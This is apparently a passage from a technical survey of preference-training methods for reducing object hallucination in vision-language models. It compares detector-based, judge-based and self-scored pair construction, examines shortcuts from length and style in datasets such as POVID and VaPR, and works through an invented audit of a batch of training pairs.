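Peng and colleagues work sentence by sentence because errors spread through a description. In captions of 300 MSCOCO images, real objects became rarer as the text went on and hallucinated ones became more common, except in the last tenth, where both became rarer and models tend to close with remarks about the mood of the scene. The researchers then replaced the second sentence with a sampled one that contained no hallucinated object and let the model continue. The later sentences had fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than ordinary descriptions. Replacing the third sentence instead had a similar effect.

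According to the paper's abstract, hallucinations mostly emerge early in the text, but its position data contradict this. The data support the narrower claim that errors are more common late in a description, as Lu and colleagues also found with their deletion test, and that an early error makes later ones more likely.

One weakness is that the baseline used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word, while the replacement sentence was both sampled and checked. A control with a sampled but unchecked sentence would have separated the effect of sampling from the effect of checking.

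Developers could use the same check while the model answers users. When the model wrote five candidates for each sentence and GroundingDINO judged them, the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 33.5% without any training. This made answering slower, mainly because the model had to write the extra candidates, so Peng and colleagues moved the check into training.

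The training results also support early intervention. The sentence that the program adds to the context never enters the loss directly, yet the choice of sentence made a large difference:

| Sentence added to the context | Responses with a hallucination (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|
| One without hallucinations | 4.3% |
| The model's ordinary next sentence | 8.6% |
| One with a hallucination | 14.3% |

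The model therefore benefits from learning to avoid an error while its description is still accurate. In another run, the program made a pair only at the first hallucination in each description and did not extend the context. The rate was 5.3%, so pairs made at the first error produce most of the gain, and the repeated rounds add a little.

### One detector or two

Peng and colleagues compared detectors by training a model on each one's labels and measuring how much it hallucinated on Object HalBench.

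| Detector | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinated object mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 28.0% |
| OmDet | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| GroundingDINO | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| YOLO-World | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| GroundingDINO and YOLO-World | 6.6% | 3.8% |

Using two detectors together gave a hallucination rate of 6.6%, roughly half that of the better single detector. This is higher than the final model's 4.3%, perhaps because the comparison used fewer training pairs. OmDet did worst, and the researchers observed that it often detected objects that were not in the image.

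Ignoring the objects on which the detectors disagreed also gave a lower rate (4.3%) than treating them as factual (10.3%) or as hallucinated (8.3%).

This comparison measures the trained model, so it shows which labels are more useful but not how many are wrong. Estimating that number requires the detector's precision and recall.

### From detector errors to wrong pairs

A detector's recall is the share of the objects in the image that it finds. Its precision is the share of the objects it reports that are actually in the image. The rates in this example are invented.

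Suppose the model's sampled sentences mention 1,000 objects, of which 850 are in the images and 150 are hallucinated. The detector finds 90% of the real objects and wrongly reports 10% of the hallucinated ones. It reports 765 real objects and 15 hallucinated ones, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 98%.

Rejected responses come from the objects that the detector did not find. Of these 220 objects, 135 are hallucinated and 85 are real ones that it missed, so 39% of the "hallucinated" labels are wrong despite the detector's good figures. Most mentions are correct, so even a low miss rate among them produces many false alarms.

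To see how this affects pairs, assume that each sentence mentions one object and that mistakes in a pair's two labels are independent. The table compares one detector with two of the same quality. In the middle column, the two detectors' mistakes are independent. In the last column, half of each detector's mistakes are on objects the other also gets wrong.

| | One detector | Two, independent mistakes | Two, half of mistakes shared |
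|---|---|---|---|
| "Hallucinated" labels that are wrong | 39% | 7% | 25% |
| "Factual" labels that are wrong | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Objects ignored as uncertain | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| **Of 1,000 pairs:** | | | |
| Preferred true, rejected false | 602 | 933 | 742 |
| Both true | 379 | 65 | 247 |
| Both false | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Preferred false, rejected true | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Pairs in which the chosen sentence is false and the rejected one is true are rare. The usual fault is that both sentences are true, but the rejected one mentions something the detector missed. Training on such pairs teaches the model to stop mentioning real objects that are hard to detect, such as small or half-hidden ones, which would lower its coverage.

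The second detector helps to the extent that it misses different things than the first does. Both will probably struggle with a fork at the edge of a dark table, so the last column is probably more realistic than the middle one.

A detector is more likely to miss a real object in a long sentence, because long sentences tend to mention more objects. If a sentence mentions three real objects, a detector with 90% recall has a 27% chance of missing at least one. If two such detectors make independent mistakes, the chance that both miss the same object is 3%.

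Labels also become less reliable as the model improves. If only 50 of the 1,000 mentions were hallucinated, the single detector would correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 real objects, so 68% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. With two independent detectors, the figure would be 19%. This affects any method that repeats sampling and training, and models that start out more accurate than LLaVA-1.5.

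The example does not reproduce all of Peng and colleagues' findings. In the column with independent mistakes, 85% of the uncertain objects are real, so treating them as factual should be the safer guess, but it did more harm in their experiment. They suggest this happened because false objects entered the context and affected every later pair. Real detectors may also report absent objects more often than the invented ones in the example do.

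### Ranking answers by a CHAIR score

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that compares whole answers with one detector. The model writes two answers to each question in LLaVA's instruction data. DETR, a detector trained on MSCOCO's 80 object categories, lists the objects in the image. Each answer then gets an object-level CHAIR score, which is the share of its object mentions that are not on DETR's list. The answer with the lower score becomes the preferred response.

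The method discards pairs with equal scores, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5. Many of the questions probably produce two answers that name either no listed objects or only correct ones. Keeping the ties and choosing the winners at random gave somewhat worse results in most tests. In the strongest setting, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination was 17.2% with the ties and 14.7% without them.

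The score is a ratio that counts every mention, so an answer that repeats a hallucinated object gets a higher score, as Compagnoni and colleagues point out. Repeating real objects lowers the score. An answer with one false object and four real ones scores 20%, but if it mentions each real object twice, it scores 11%. Detector errors also change the score more for answers with fewer mentions. If DETR misses a cup that two answers each correctly mention once, the error adds 20 points to the score of an answer with five mentions but only 10 points to one with ten. The longer answer can then be preferred because of the detector's error.

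The trained models hallucinated much less but also described less of the picture. The constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss controls this trade-off, as the AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5 show:

| Training | Object mentions hallucinated (CHAIR) | Descriptions with a hallucination (Hal) | Coverage (Cover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 3.8 | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| $\beta=0.3$ | 3.2 | 16.2 | 47.4 |
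| $\beta=0.2$ | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 |

If DETR often misses real objects, coverage should drop somewhat. But saying less improves the CHAIR score even when the detector is perfect, so we can't tell the cause from these results. AMBER is the most useful of the benchmarks here because its object labels go beyond the 80 kinds that the training rewarded, while benchmarks that apply CHAIR to MSCOCO images use almost the same measure as the training.

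### Language models and classifiers as judges

HA-DPO (2023) was an early method that used a language model as the judge. GPT-4 compared the model's description of a Visual Genome image with the human annotations, identified the hallucinated parts and wrote a corrected version. It then rewrote both versions in its own style so that the model in training could not tell them apart by style. Visual Genome images are annotated with an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships each, so GPT-4 could catch a wrong colour that a detector would ignore. However, annotators never label everything, and GPT-4 could mistake a true statement about something they left out for a hallucination. In Peng and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 trained on HA-DPO's data hallucinated in 37.0% of Object HalBench responses. Adding 6,000 SENTINEL pairs to the roughly 4,400 from HA-DPO lowered this to 8.0%.

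In *OViP*, the judge compares answers with a reference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, have the model write 16 answers to each question during training, and a language model scores each one by how well it matches the dataset's own answer. A pair has to satisfy

$$|r^+-r^-|>\max(\delta,\,2\sigma_r),\qquad r^+>\tau_{\text{pos}},\qquad r^-<\tau_{\text{neg}},$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of all 16 scores, and $\delta$, $\tau_{\text{pos}}$ and $\tau_{\text{neg}}$ are fixed thresholds. The highest and lowest of any set of scores are always at least two standard deviations apart, so $2\sigma_r$ mainly excludes pairs from the middle of the range. The constant $\delta$ excludes questions on which all the answers are about equally good. If every answer is poor, the dataset's answer becomes the preferred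 response.

The scoring formula takes only the answer and the reference as inputs, so the judge doesn't use the image. A correct detail that the reference omits may lose marks or gain none, and a false detail may go unpenalized if the reference doesn't mention it. Liu and colleagues replaced the text-only GPT-4 judge in MMHal-Bench with one that takes the image, because text-only judging introduces errors.

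In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, as a hallucination classifier. An added layer outputs the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. The classifier receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the answer being checked. It scores the answer as a whole because the researchers doubt that counting wrong elements captures how serious a hallucination is.

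The training labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a language model that cannot process images. It rated 8,400 LLaVA-1.5 answers from 0 to 6, using the question, a reference answer and the MSCOCO labels of the objects in the picture. Ratings of 0 to 2 meant that the answer contained a hallucination.

The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out examples. This is the clearest accuracy figure for any of these judges, but it measures agreement with another model, and nobody compared either with human judgments. If DeepSeek-V3 misses a wrong colour that the reference doesn't mention, the classifier learns to miss it too. Some of the 10% disagreement could also be cases where the classifier was right and DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, since only the classifier has the image.

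The model being trained writes five answers to each question. The answer with the lowest hallucination probability becomes the preferred response, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected response. The method drops the question unless the lowest probability is below 0.5 and the highest is at least 0.5.

Yu and colleagues also reduce the effect of wrong labels in the loss. They give each pair an extra weight that depends on $d$, the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, where an implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of the round:

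$$w(d)=\frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{d})(1+\nu e^{-d})}+\frac{2}{\nu+1},\qquad \nu=3.$$

The fraction is the probability of a tie in a paired-comparison model that allows ties. The weight is 1 when $d=0$, about 0.61 when $d$ is 3 or −3, and approaches 0.5 for larger differences. If the model in training strongly favours the answer that the classifier rejected, the label may be wrong, so the pair counts for less. The weighting lowered the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination from 13.7% to 12.3%.

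### Scoring without an outside judge

IRIS dispenses with the judge altogether. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, first train the model on correct answers, and then have it write several answers to each question and score them with its own probabilities. The basic quantity is again an implicit reward, here the change in an answer's average log-probability per token between two successive versions of the model:

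$$r_{\text{image}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid v,x)},\qquad r_{\text{text}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question and $v$ the image. Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from scoring differently just because they are long. The final score subtracts a penalty when the answer gained more without the image than with it:

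$$S=r_{\text{image}}-\gamma\,\max(0,\;r_{\text{text}}-r_{\text{image}}).$$

The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Take three answers with invented values and $\gamma=1$:

| Answer | $r_{\text{image}}$ | $r_{\text{text}}$ | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

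Without the penalty, C would be the rejected response. With it, B is, because its gain depended more on language than on the picture.

The penalty targets hallucinations that come from language habits and does not protect against errors of perception. If the model mistakes a kettle for a teapot, the image supports the wrong word, and the answer can get a high score. The reward also measures what recent training has made more probable, which is evidence of accuracy only if that training moved the model towards accurate answers, as the first stage is meant to ensure. A filter removes degenerate answers and pairs with a strong length bias. The method keeps some of these examples by using the dataset's answer as the preferred response, so not all preferred responses are the model's own.

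### When every sampled answer contains an error

The top-ranked response may still contain hallucinations, especially if it is long. Suppose each description makes ten claims, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, and the judge never makes a mistake. Only 11% of descriptions would be free of errors. The table gives the chance of getting a fully accurate preferred response with different methods.

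| What the developer resamples | Chance of an accurate preferred response |
|---|---|
| The whole description, 2 times | 20% |
| The whole description, 5 times | 43% |
| Each two-claim sentence, 5 times | 97% |
| Each claim, 5 times | 99.7% |

The lower rows are too optimistic because real errors are not independent. A model that mistakes a kettle for a teapot will probably do so in every sample. Still, smaller units have a large advantage, and SENTINEL benefits from it by choosing among sentences.

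TPR, which Peng and colleagues list as TPO, works on topics, the separate things a description covers. The model generates alternatives for each topic, and TPR combines the best into the preferred response and the worst into the rejected one. If every sampled description of a kitchen gets something wrong, TPR can still take a correct description of the woman's apron from one sample and of the kettle from another. Combining them this way also makes the gap between the two responses wider than it would be by chance. The drawback is that the model never wrote either response as a whole. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, TPR lowered the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination to 5.6%, close to SENTINEL's 4.3%, but the model's MM-Vet score fell from 31.0 to 25.7.

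Researchers disagree about how much an error in the preferred response matters. Yu and colleagues argue that training reinforces whatever the preferred response contains, so that response has to be free of errors. When they also kept the questions on which all five answers fell on the same side of 0.5, the dataset nearly doubled but the results got worse. The share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination rose from 13.7% to 19.0%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate rose from 34% to 65%, above the untrained model's 61%.

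In contrast, Li and colleagues argue in *IRIS* that preference training depends on relative comparisons, so a model can improve even when both answers contain hallucinations, as long as the preferred one is better more often than not. Lu and colleagues' results with unchecked preferred responses are consistent with this view.

The location of the errors may help reconcile these findings. Lu and colleagues' two answers share some text, and errors in that text largely cancel out, but two separately sampled answers may contain different errors. If the preferred one invents a chair and the rejected one invents a dog and a bench, training raises the probability of the chair. The filtering experiment doesn't settle the matter, though, because it removed two kinds of question at once. When all five answers are hallucinated, the preferred response is bad, and when all five are clean, training pushes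 the model away from a true description. Either kind could have caused the damage.

### Attributes and relations

Detectors are far better at checking whether an object is in the image than at checking anything else. In SENTINEL's cat example, the parser produces "little", "black" and "next to", but the method passes only the cat, the chair and the table to the detectors, so a description of a large white cat under the chair would get the same label. A detector also returns a box around each object it finds, which a developer could use to check counts or left-right positions, but SENTINEL uses only whether an object was found.

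| Method | What the judge works from | Attributes and relations |
|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | The image, through two detectors | Not checked |
| CHAIR-DPO (Compagnoni and colleagues) | The image, through one detector with 80 kinds of object | Not checked |
| HA-DPO | Visual Genome's annotations | Checked where annotators recorded them |
| OViP | The dataset's answer | Checked where the answer mentions them |
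| Yu and colleagues | The image and the correct answer | Checked, as far as labels from a text-only model allow |
| IRIS | The model's own probabilities | No separate check |

Even so, training on object labels seems to help a little with other errors. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, SENTINEL raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 by 6.3 points for object existence (82.4 to 88.7), 4.9 for number, 2.9 for relations and 1.0 for actions. The model may have learned to rely more on the image in general, but the smaller gains suggest that a dataset meant to correct colours, actions or positions needs a judge that can check them.

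## Checking the pairs before training

Detectors and other judges check claims one at a time and get some wrong. A preference pair can also be bad training data when every label is right, because DPO learns from any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including differences unrelated to the image.

### How a pair fails

A pair does the most harm when its rejected response is correct, because training then makes a true statement less probable. When both responses hallucinate, only the errors unique to the preferred response matter, since shared errors largely cancel out. A pair whose responses paraphrase each other mostly wastes computation, but many such pairs can teach the model to favor certain phrasings.

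Differences in length, style or source between the preferred and rejected responses do harm when they are consistent across most pairs in a dataset. Length matters because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 116, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, whether the token is true or false. The preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's by 11.6, so with $\beta=0.1$ the quantity $z$ rises by 0.16 and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about the image. Style can provide a similar shortcut if, for example, most preferred responses begin "The image features" and most rejected ones do not.

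Vision-language models may be especially prone to this. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) cites the mDPO finding that models can ignore the image and rely mainly on the text.

### Apple's reward-model test

Amirloo and colleagues, who work at Apple, found strong signs of a shortcut by testing reward models on data they had not trained on. They trained each reward model to give the preferred response of a pair a higher score than the rejected one, then measured how often it did so on held-out pairs from three datasets. POVID's rejected responses are correct answers that GPT-4V corrupted. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's answers, so the edited text is the preferred response. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked answers from 12 different models. Guessing would score 0.50. These are the results for reward models based on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

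| Training pairs | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| RLHF-V | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| POVID and RLHF-V | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| VLFeedback | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

A reward model that had learned nothing transferable would score about 0.50 on the other dataset. Scores of 0.24 and 0.12 mean that the models had learned rules that usually pick the wrong answer there. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the reward model recognizes the original, unedited response. A model trained on POVID, where the original is preferred, would learn to favor originals and fail on RLHF-V, where the original is rejected. A model trained on RLHF-V would learn the reverse rule and fail on POVID.

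Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. Amirloo and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.6-34B, which had not been trained on the pairs, to judge which answer was better. It agreed with 98.6% of the POVID labels and 93.9% of the RLHF-V labels, so the labels in both datasets largely fit the same standard.

Training on both datasets together raised the lower score to 0.76, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis. The combined model could still have learned opposite rules for the two datasets, which it could tell apart because their prompts and images differ. Its score of 0.53 on VLFeedback is consistent with this.

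The consequences were worst in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Amirloo and colleagues tried two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. With the POVID reward model, the responses collapsed during training under both. With the VLFeedback reward model, training was stable, but the results did not reliably beat ordinary DPO. The researchers attribute the difference to VLFeedback's size and to its ranked answers, which resemble the answers the reward model later scores. A preference for unedited text would be little help in reinforcement learning, because none of the answers have been edited.

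DPO on the same POVID pairs did not collapse. It raised the POPE score of LLaVA-1.6-7B from 86.4 to 88.1, though MM-Vet fell from 43.9 to 40.6. Pairs with a shortcut can therefore still be useful for DPO, but the shortcut makes a falling loss poor evidence of learning.

### VaPR

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) measured these differences in several published datasets and built one meant to avoid them. They counted the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and compared the answers' lengths in tokens. The table includes RLAIF-V and CSR, which both build pairs from model-written answers that models then score.

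| Dataset | Word edits, all pairs | Word edits, answers over 100 tokens | Average length difference | Pairs with the longer rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 19 | 3 | 79% |
| POVID | 30 | 53 | 16 | 76% |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 65 | 18 | 59% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 76 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | 97 | 97 | 27 | 62% |

The second column is the fairer comparison, because long answers need more edits and CSR has only long answers. VaPR's lead is smaller there but still large.

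The last column shows that VaPR's rejected response is the longer one in 79% of pairs, but in those pairs it is longer by only one token on average, compared with 13 tokens in POVID. POVID's imbalance comes mostly from short answers, where the rejected response is longer 90% of the time. Someone who always chose the shorter answer would get nine out of ten of those pairs right without looking at the image or reading either answer.

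VaPR makes hard negatives in three stages:

1. A filter removes unsuitable examples from LLaVA's instruction data, such as multiple-choice questions, text-only tasks and questions about reading text in images. About 270,000 examples remain.
2. A program sorts them by keyword into ten categories, so that "where" marks a question about position and "many" a question about number. It then samples from each category, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers to the yes-or-no questions.
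3. GPT-4o edits each correct answer under a prompt written for its category. The prompt asks for a realistic error in the part that answers the question and for as little other change as possible. The editor works from the text and does not receive the image.

A general prompt had led the editor to make irrelevant changes and add words. With the prompt for objects, the editor changed "hard wood floors" to "carpeted floors" and left the rest of the sentence the same.

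Captions take an extra step. GPT-4o first lists the details it could change, such as a colour or a position, and a program then picks between half and three-quarters of them for editing. In one rejected caption, a green jet with white and pink accents becomes yellow with purple and orange accents, and tall buildings become short. These edits add many errors to the caption but hardly change its length.

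To stop the editor from reusing the same few values, the program keeps a penalty list of the most common replacement colours and numbers. If an edit uses a value on the list, the editor tries again, and after a second failure the example goes back into the pool. But the list pushes the editor towards rarer values. One published edit gives a living room a turquoise colour scheme with turquoise elements on the brick wall. If turquoise appears mostly in rejected responses, it becomes a new shortcut for telling them apart from preferred ones.

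The finished dataset has 30,000 pairs, and using GPT-4o cost about $300. Three annotators, including the paper's authors, checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria for a hard negative. At that rate, about 900 of the 30,000 would not. The annotators knew which answer was the rejected one and judged only whether its content differed enough from the other, so they could have missed errors in the preferred response.

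Wadhawan and colleagues trained six models on the pairs and tested them on ten benchmarks, most of which measure general ability. The average gain was 6.5% for the LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 64.8 to 76.2. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone lowered the score from 64.8 to 64.0, so the gain came from the contrast within the pairs.

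The evidence on hallucination is weaker. POPE was the only dedicated hallucination test among the ten benchmarks, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on it fell from 85.9 to 85.4. Qwen2-VL-2B's score rose from 86.5 to 88.3, and the other models' scores changed by less than a point. No benchmark measured coverage or hallucinations in free descriptions.

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored higher on LLaVA-Bench after training on 10,000 VaPR pairs than after training on POVID's 17,000 (74.4 against 67.2), but slightly lower on POPE (85.2 against 85.9). The two sets also contain different questions, so the differences in scores cannot be attributed to length and style alone.

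During training on POVID, the model's implicit reward soon favoured the preferred response in nearly all pairs, with the share quickly reaching 1. Wadhawan and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to length and style, and Apple's 0.99 on held-out POVID pairs is consistent with that. On VaPR the share rose gradually. With SIMA, a method in which the model writes two answers and chooses between them itself, a fifth of the pairs were duplicates and the share stayed around 0.5.

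An open model can do the editing too. With Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4o, the average length difference was 6 tokens, and the trained models reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's edits.

### A loss that tolerates wrong pairs

Some bad pairs survive any filter, so some developers also change the loss. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts from RLAIF-V and adds two rejected responses to each example. The model writes one with the image masked and the other with the question masked. A model that cannot see the picture may still say correctly that a bear is brown, and this answer is added to the data as a rejected response.

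Their loss, NaPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}}=\frac{1-\sigma(z)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(z)$. At $q=1$ it is $1-\sigma(z)$, the mean absolute error, which learns more slowly but is less sensitive to wrong labels. Differentiating shows why. DPO weights a pair by $\sigma(-z)$, and NaPO by $\sigma(z)^q\,\sigma(-z)$:

| Weight of the pair | $z=-3$ | $z=0$ | $z=3$ |
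|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| NaPO, $q=0.5$ | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NaPO, $q=1$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A strongly negative $z$ means that training has so far moved the model against the pair's label. DPO gives such a pair nearly its full weight, while NaPO gives it little. NaPO's low weight is appropriate if the label is wrong, but not if the model still favors a real hallucination.

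NaPO sets $q$ during training from the reward margin $\psi$, which is $z$ or a version of it averaged over tokens:

$$q=1-\sigma(\alpha\psi).$$

Zhang and colleagues chose this rule after labelling 100 responses by hand and finding that wrongly rejected ones tended to have smaller margins. A smaller margin gives a larger $q$ and more tolerance, but the published constants seem too small for this to matter much. With $\alpha=0.01$, a margin of 3 gives $q=0.49$, compared with 0.50 at a margin of zero. Yet they report that measuring the margin the wrong way hurt performance considerably, so their code may scale the margin differently.

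On Object HalBench, 53.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses contained a hallucination before training and 25.7% after the full method. With DPO in place of NaPO on the same data, the rate was 29.0%, or ten more of the test's 300 descriptions. NaPO's advantage over DPO was larger on VLind-Bench, which measures how much a model relies on language habits and common sense instead of the image. NaPO scored 58.9 for common-sense bias and 44.0 for language habits, while DPO scored 43.4 and 32.2 (higher is better).

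### Weighting pairs by difficulty

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, address the opposite problem, pairs that are too easy. They observed that DPO fits easy pairs quickly and learns less from hard ones, and that the model's general ability suffers. They estimate difficulty with two existing models, treating a pair as easy when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one. CLIP measures how much better the preferred response matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5 measures how much more probable the preferred response is.

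The method converts each gap to a value between 0 and 1 according to its place in the dataset. It then averages the two values, giving more weight to whichever model more often ranks the preferred response higher, and adds 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, lies between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, and it multiplies $z$ inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat\beta z).$$

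This gives easy pairs more weight at first and less later in training, although the paper describes it as giving them less weight. A pair's weight is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta z)$. At the start, when $z=0$, the easiest pair has a weight of 1 and the hardest 0.5. The two weights are equal at $z\approx0.88$. By $z=3$, the easiest pair's weight is 0.005 and the hardest pair's is 0.047. Easy pairs therefore affect the model strongly at first and then very little, which limits how far the model moves to fit them.

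Qiu and colleagues tested this on the BPO dataset of edited answers and answers from weakened images. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with SEED-Bench and GQA as tests of general ability:

| Training | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | SEED-Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 59.8 |

The weighting reduced hallucination with almost no loss of coverage, and it recovered most of the general ability lost through DPO. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs instead lowered SEED-Bench scores to between 50 and 52, below the score with no filtering. The researchers suggest that deletion also discards useful variety.

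When a pair has a small gap, DA-DPO maintains its influence because the pair may be instructive, while NaPO reduces it because the label may be wrong. Either choice can be right, depending on the pair. Qiu and colleagues sorted the data by gap and trained a separate model on each quarter. They concluded that the quarter with the second-smallest gaps helped most, and attributed the weaker results from the smallest gaps to noise, such as rejected answers that are actually correct. But with CLIP's estimates, the quarter with the smallest gaps gave the lowest response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench (41.3%, against 43.0% for the next quarter).

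Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a third criterion, the severity of the hallucination. A false sentence scores higher if it contains several types of error or if the model fails to recognize it as false. The score multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss, so training penalizes severe errors more strongly.

None of these weights can tell a hard pair from a mislabelled one, and someone has to look at the image to find out.

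### Auditing a batch of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has made 1,000 pairs, with LLaVA-Instruct answers as the preferred responses. A language model wrote 500 of the rejected responses by adding errors to the preferred answers without seeing the images. The model in training wrote the other 500 by answering from photographs with added noise. The results below are invented.

The developer draws 100 pairs at random from each half to be checked by hand. A checker sees the image, the question and the two answers in random order, without knowing which answer is the rejected one, and marks every false claim.

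| What the checker finds | Edited answers | Answers from noised images |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred true, rejected false | 84 | 61 |
| Both true, different content | 7 | 9 |
| Paraphrases | 1 | 14 |
| Both false | 7 | 9 |
| Preferred false, rejected true | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected answer only describes blur | 0 | 6 |

With samples this small, the 61 could easily be 52 or 70 in the whole half, but the faults are clear enough to act on. In five of the seven edited answers that turned out to be true, the editor had added an object that was in the picture. The developer therefore forbids added objects or gives the editor a full list of what the image contains.

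In the noised half, some images have too little noise and others too much. Changing the noise level for all of them would reduce one problem and worsen the other, so the developer sets it separately for each image.

The dataset's own answers are wrong in 18 of the 200 pairs. In the edited half, the same error usually appears in both responses and cancels out. In the noised half, it often appears only in the preferred response, so the developer corrects those responses first.

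**Comparing lengths.** The rejected response is longer in 390 of the 500 edited pairs and in 205 of the 500 noised pairs. Choosing the shorter answer is therefore right for 78% of the edited pairs, a problem that the batch-wide figure of 59.5% makes easy to miss. To fix it, the developer tells the editor to replace words without adding any, and sends back every edit that changes the length by more than a tenth. Deleting edited pairs until the rejected response was longer in exactly half would leave only 220 of the 500, and Qiu and colleagues' experiment gives a reason not to discard data.

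The developer tries BDHS's similarity limit of 0.97 on the hand-checked pairs. In the noised half, it flags 12 of the 14 paraphrases and five good pairs. In the edited half, it flags the only paraphrase and 30 of the 84 good pairs, because changing "red" to "blue" in a long caption barely lowers the similarity score.

The threshold therefore suits only the noised half, where it would flag about 85 pairs. The developer regenerates these with more noise. A search for words such as "blurry" and "pixelated" finds about 30 others, which need less noise. For the edited half, a more useful check is to ask a language model whether both texts could be true of the same picture.

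One way to check the pairs is to train a classifier that never sees the image. Benchmark builders use a similar check. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, also tests models without the image to see whether the text alone is enough to answer.

A small language model reads the question and the two answers, shown in random order, and learns to pick the preferred one. The developer trains it on four-fifths of the repaired batch, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats with a different fifth held out until every pair has been tested. Pairs that share an image stay in the same fifth, so the classifier is never tested on a pair after training on others about the same image.

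The classifier without the image is right on 355 of the 500 edited pairs (71%) and 290 of the 500 noised pairs (58%). Guessing would give 50%, plus or minus about four points for 500 pairs. A second classifier that also receives the image is right on 93% of the edited pairs and 88% of the noised ones. If the two classifiers had scored about the same, training on these pairs would do little to teach the model to use the image.

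The blind classifier's accuracy does not need to fall to 50%, because false statements are often less plausible than true ones, even without the image. For example, a man is unlikely to be holding a car by its streamers. The developer reads the edited pairs on which the classifier was most confident and finds that "turquoise" and "teal" appear almost only in rejected responses. To fix this, the developer draws replacement colours in the same proportions as they occur in the preferred responses.

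This test can still miss one shortcut. The preferred response in both halves is the dataset's original text, so a classifier that only recognizes original text would do well on either. Apple's test exposed this kind of shortcut because in RLHF-V the preferred response is the edited text. The developer can do the same with 100 extra pairs in which a language model has corrected a wrong answer, so that the edited text is better.

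The blind classifier, trained on the original batch, picks the better answer in only 33 of these 100 pairs because it has been choosing the unedited text. The developer therefore has the editing model reword the preferred responses too, without changing their content, much as GPT-4 rewrote both answers in HA-DPO. Rewording can introduce errors, so the developer then checks a fresh sample by hand.

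## Whether the model must be able to make the error itself

A preference pair can pass a careful audit and still contain an error that the model in training would never make, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, hold that DPO depends heavily on on-policy data, meaning responses that the model would produce with appreciable probability. If this is true of rejected responses as well as preferred ones, a developer who edits errors into dataset answers may be wasting much of the effort, even if the errors look plausible.

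### The argument from KL divergence

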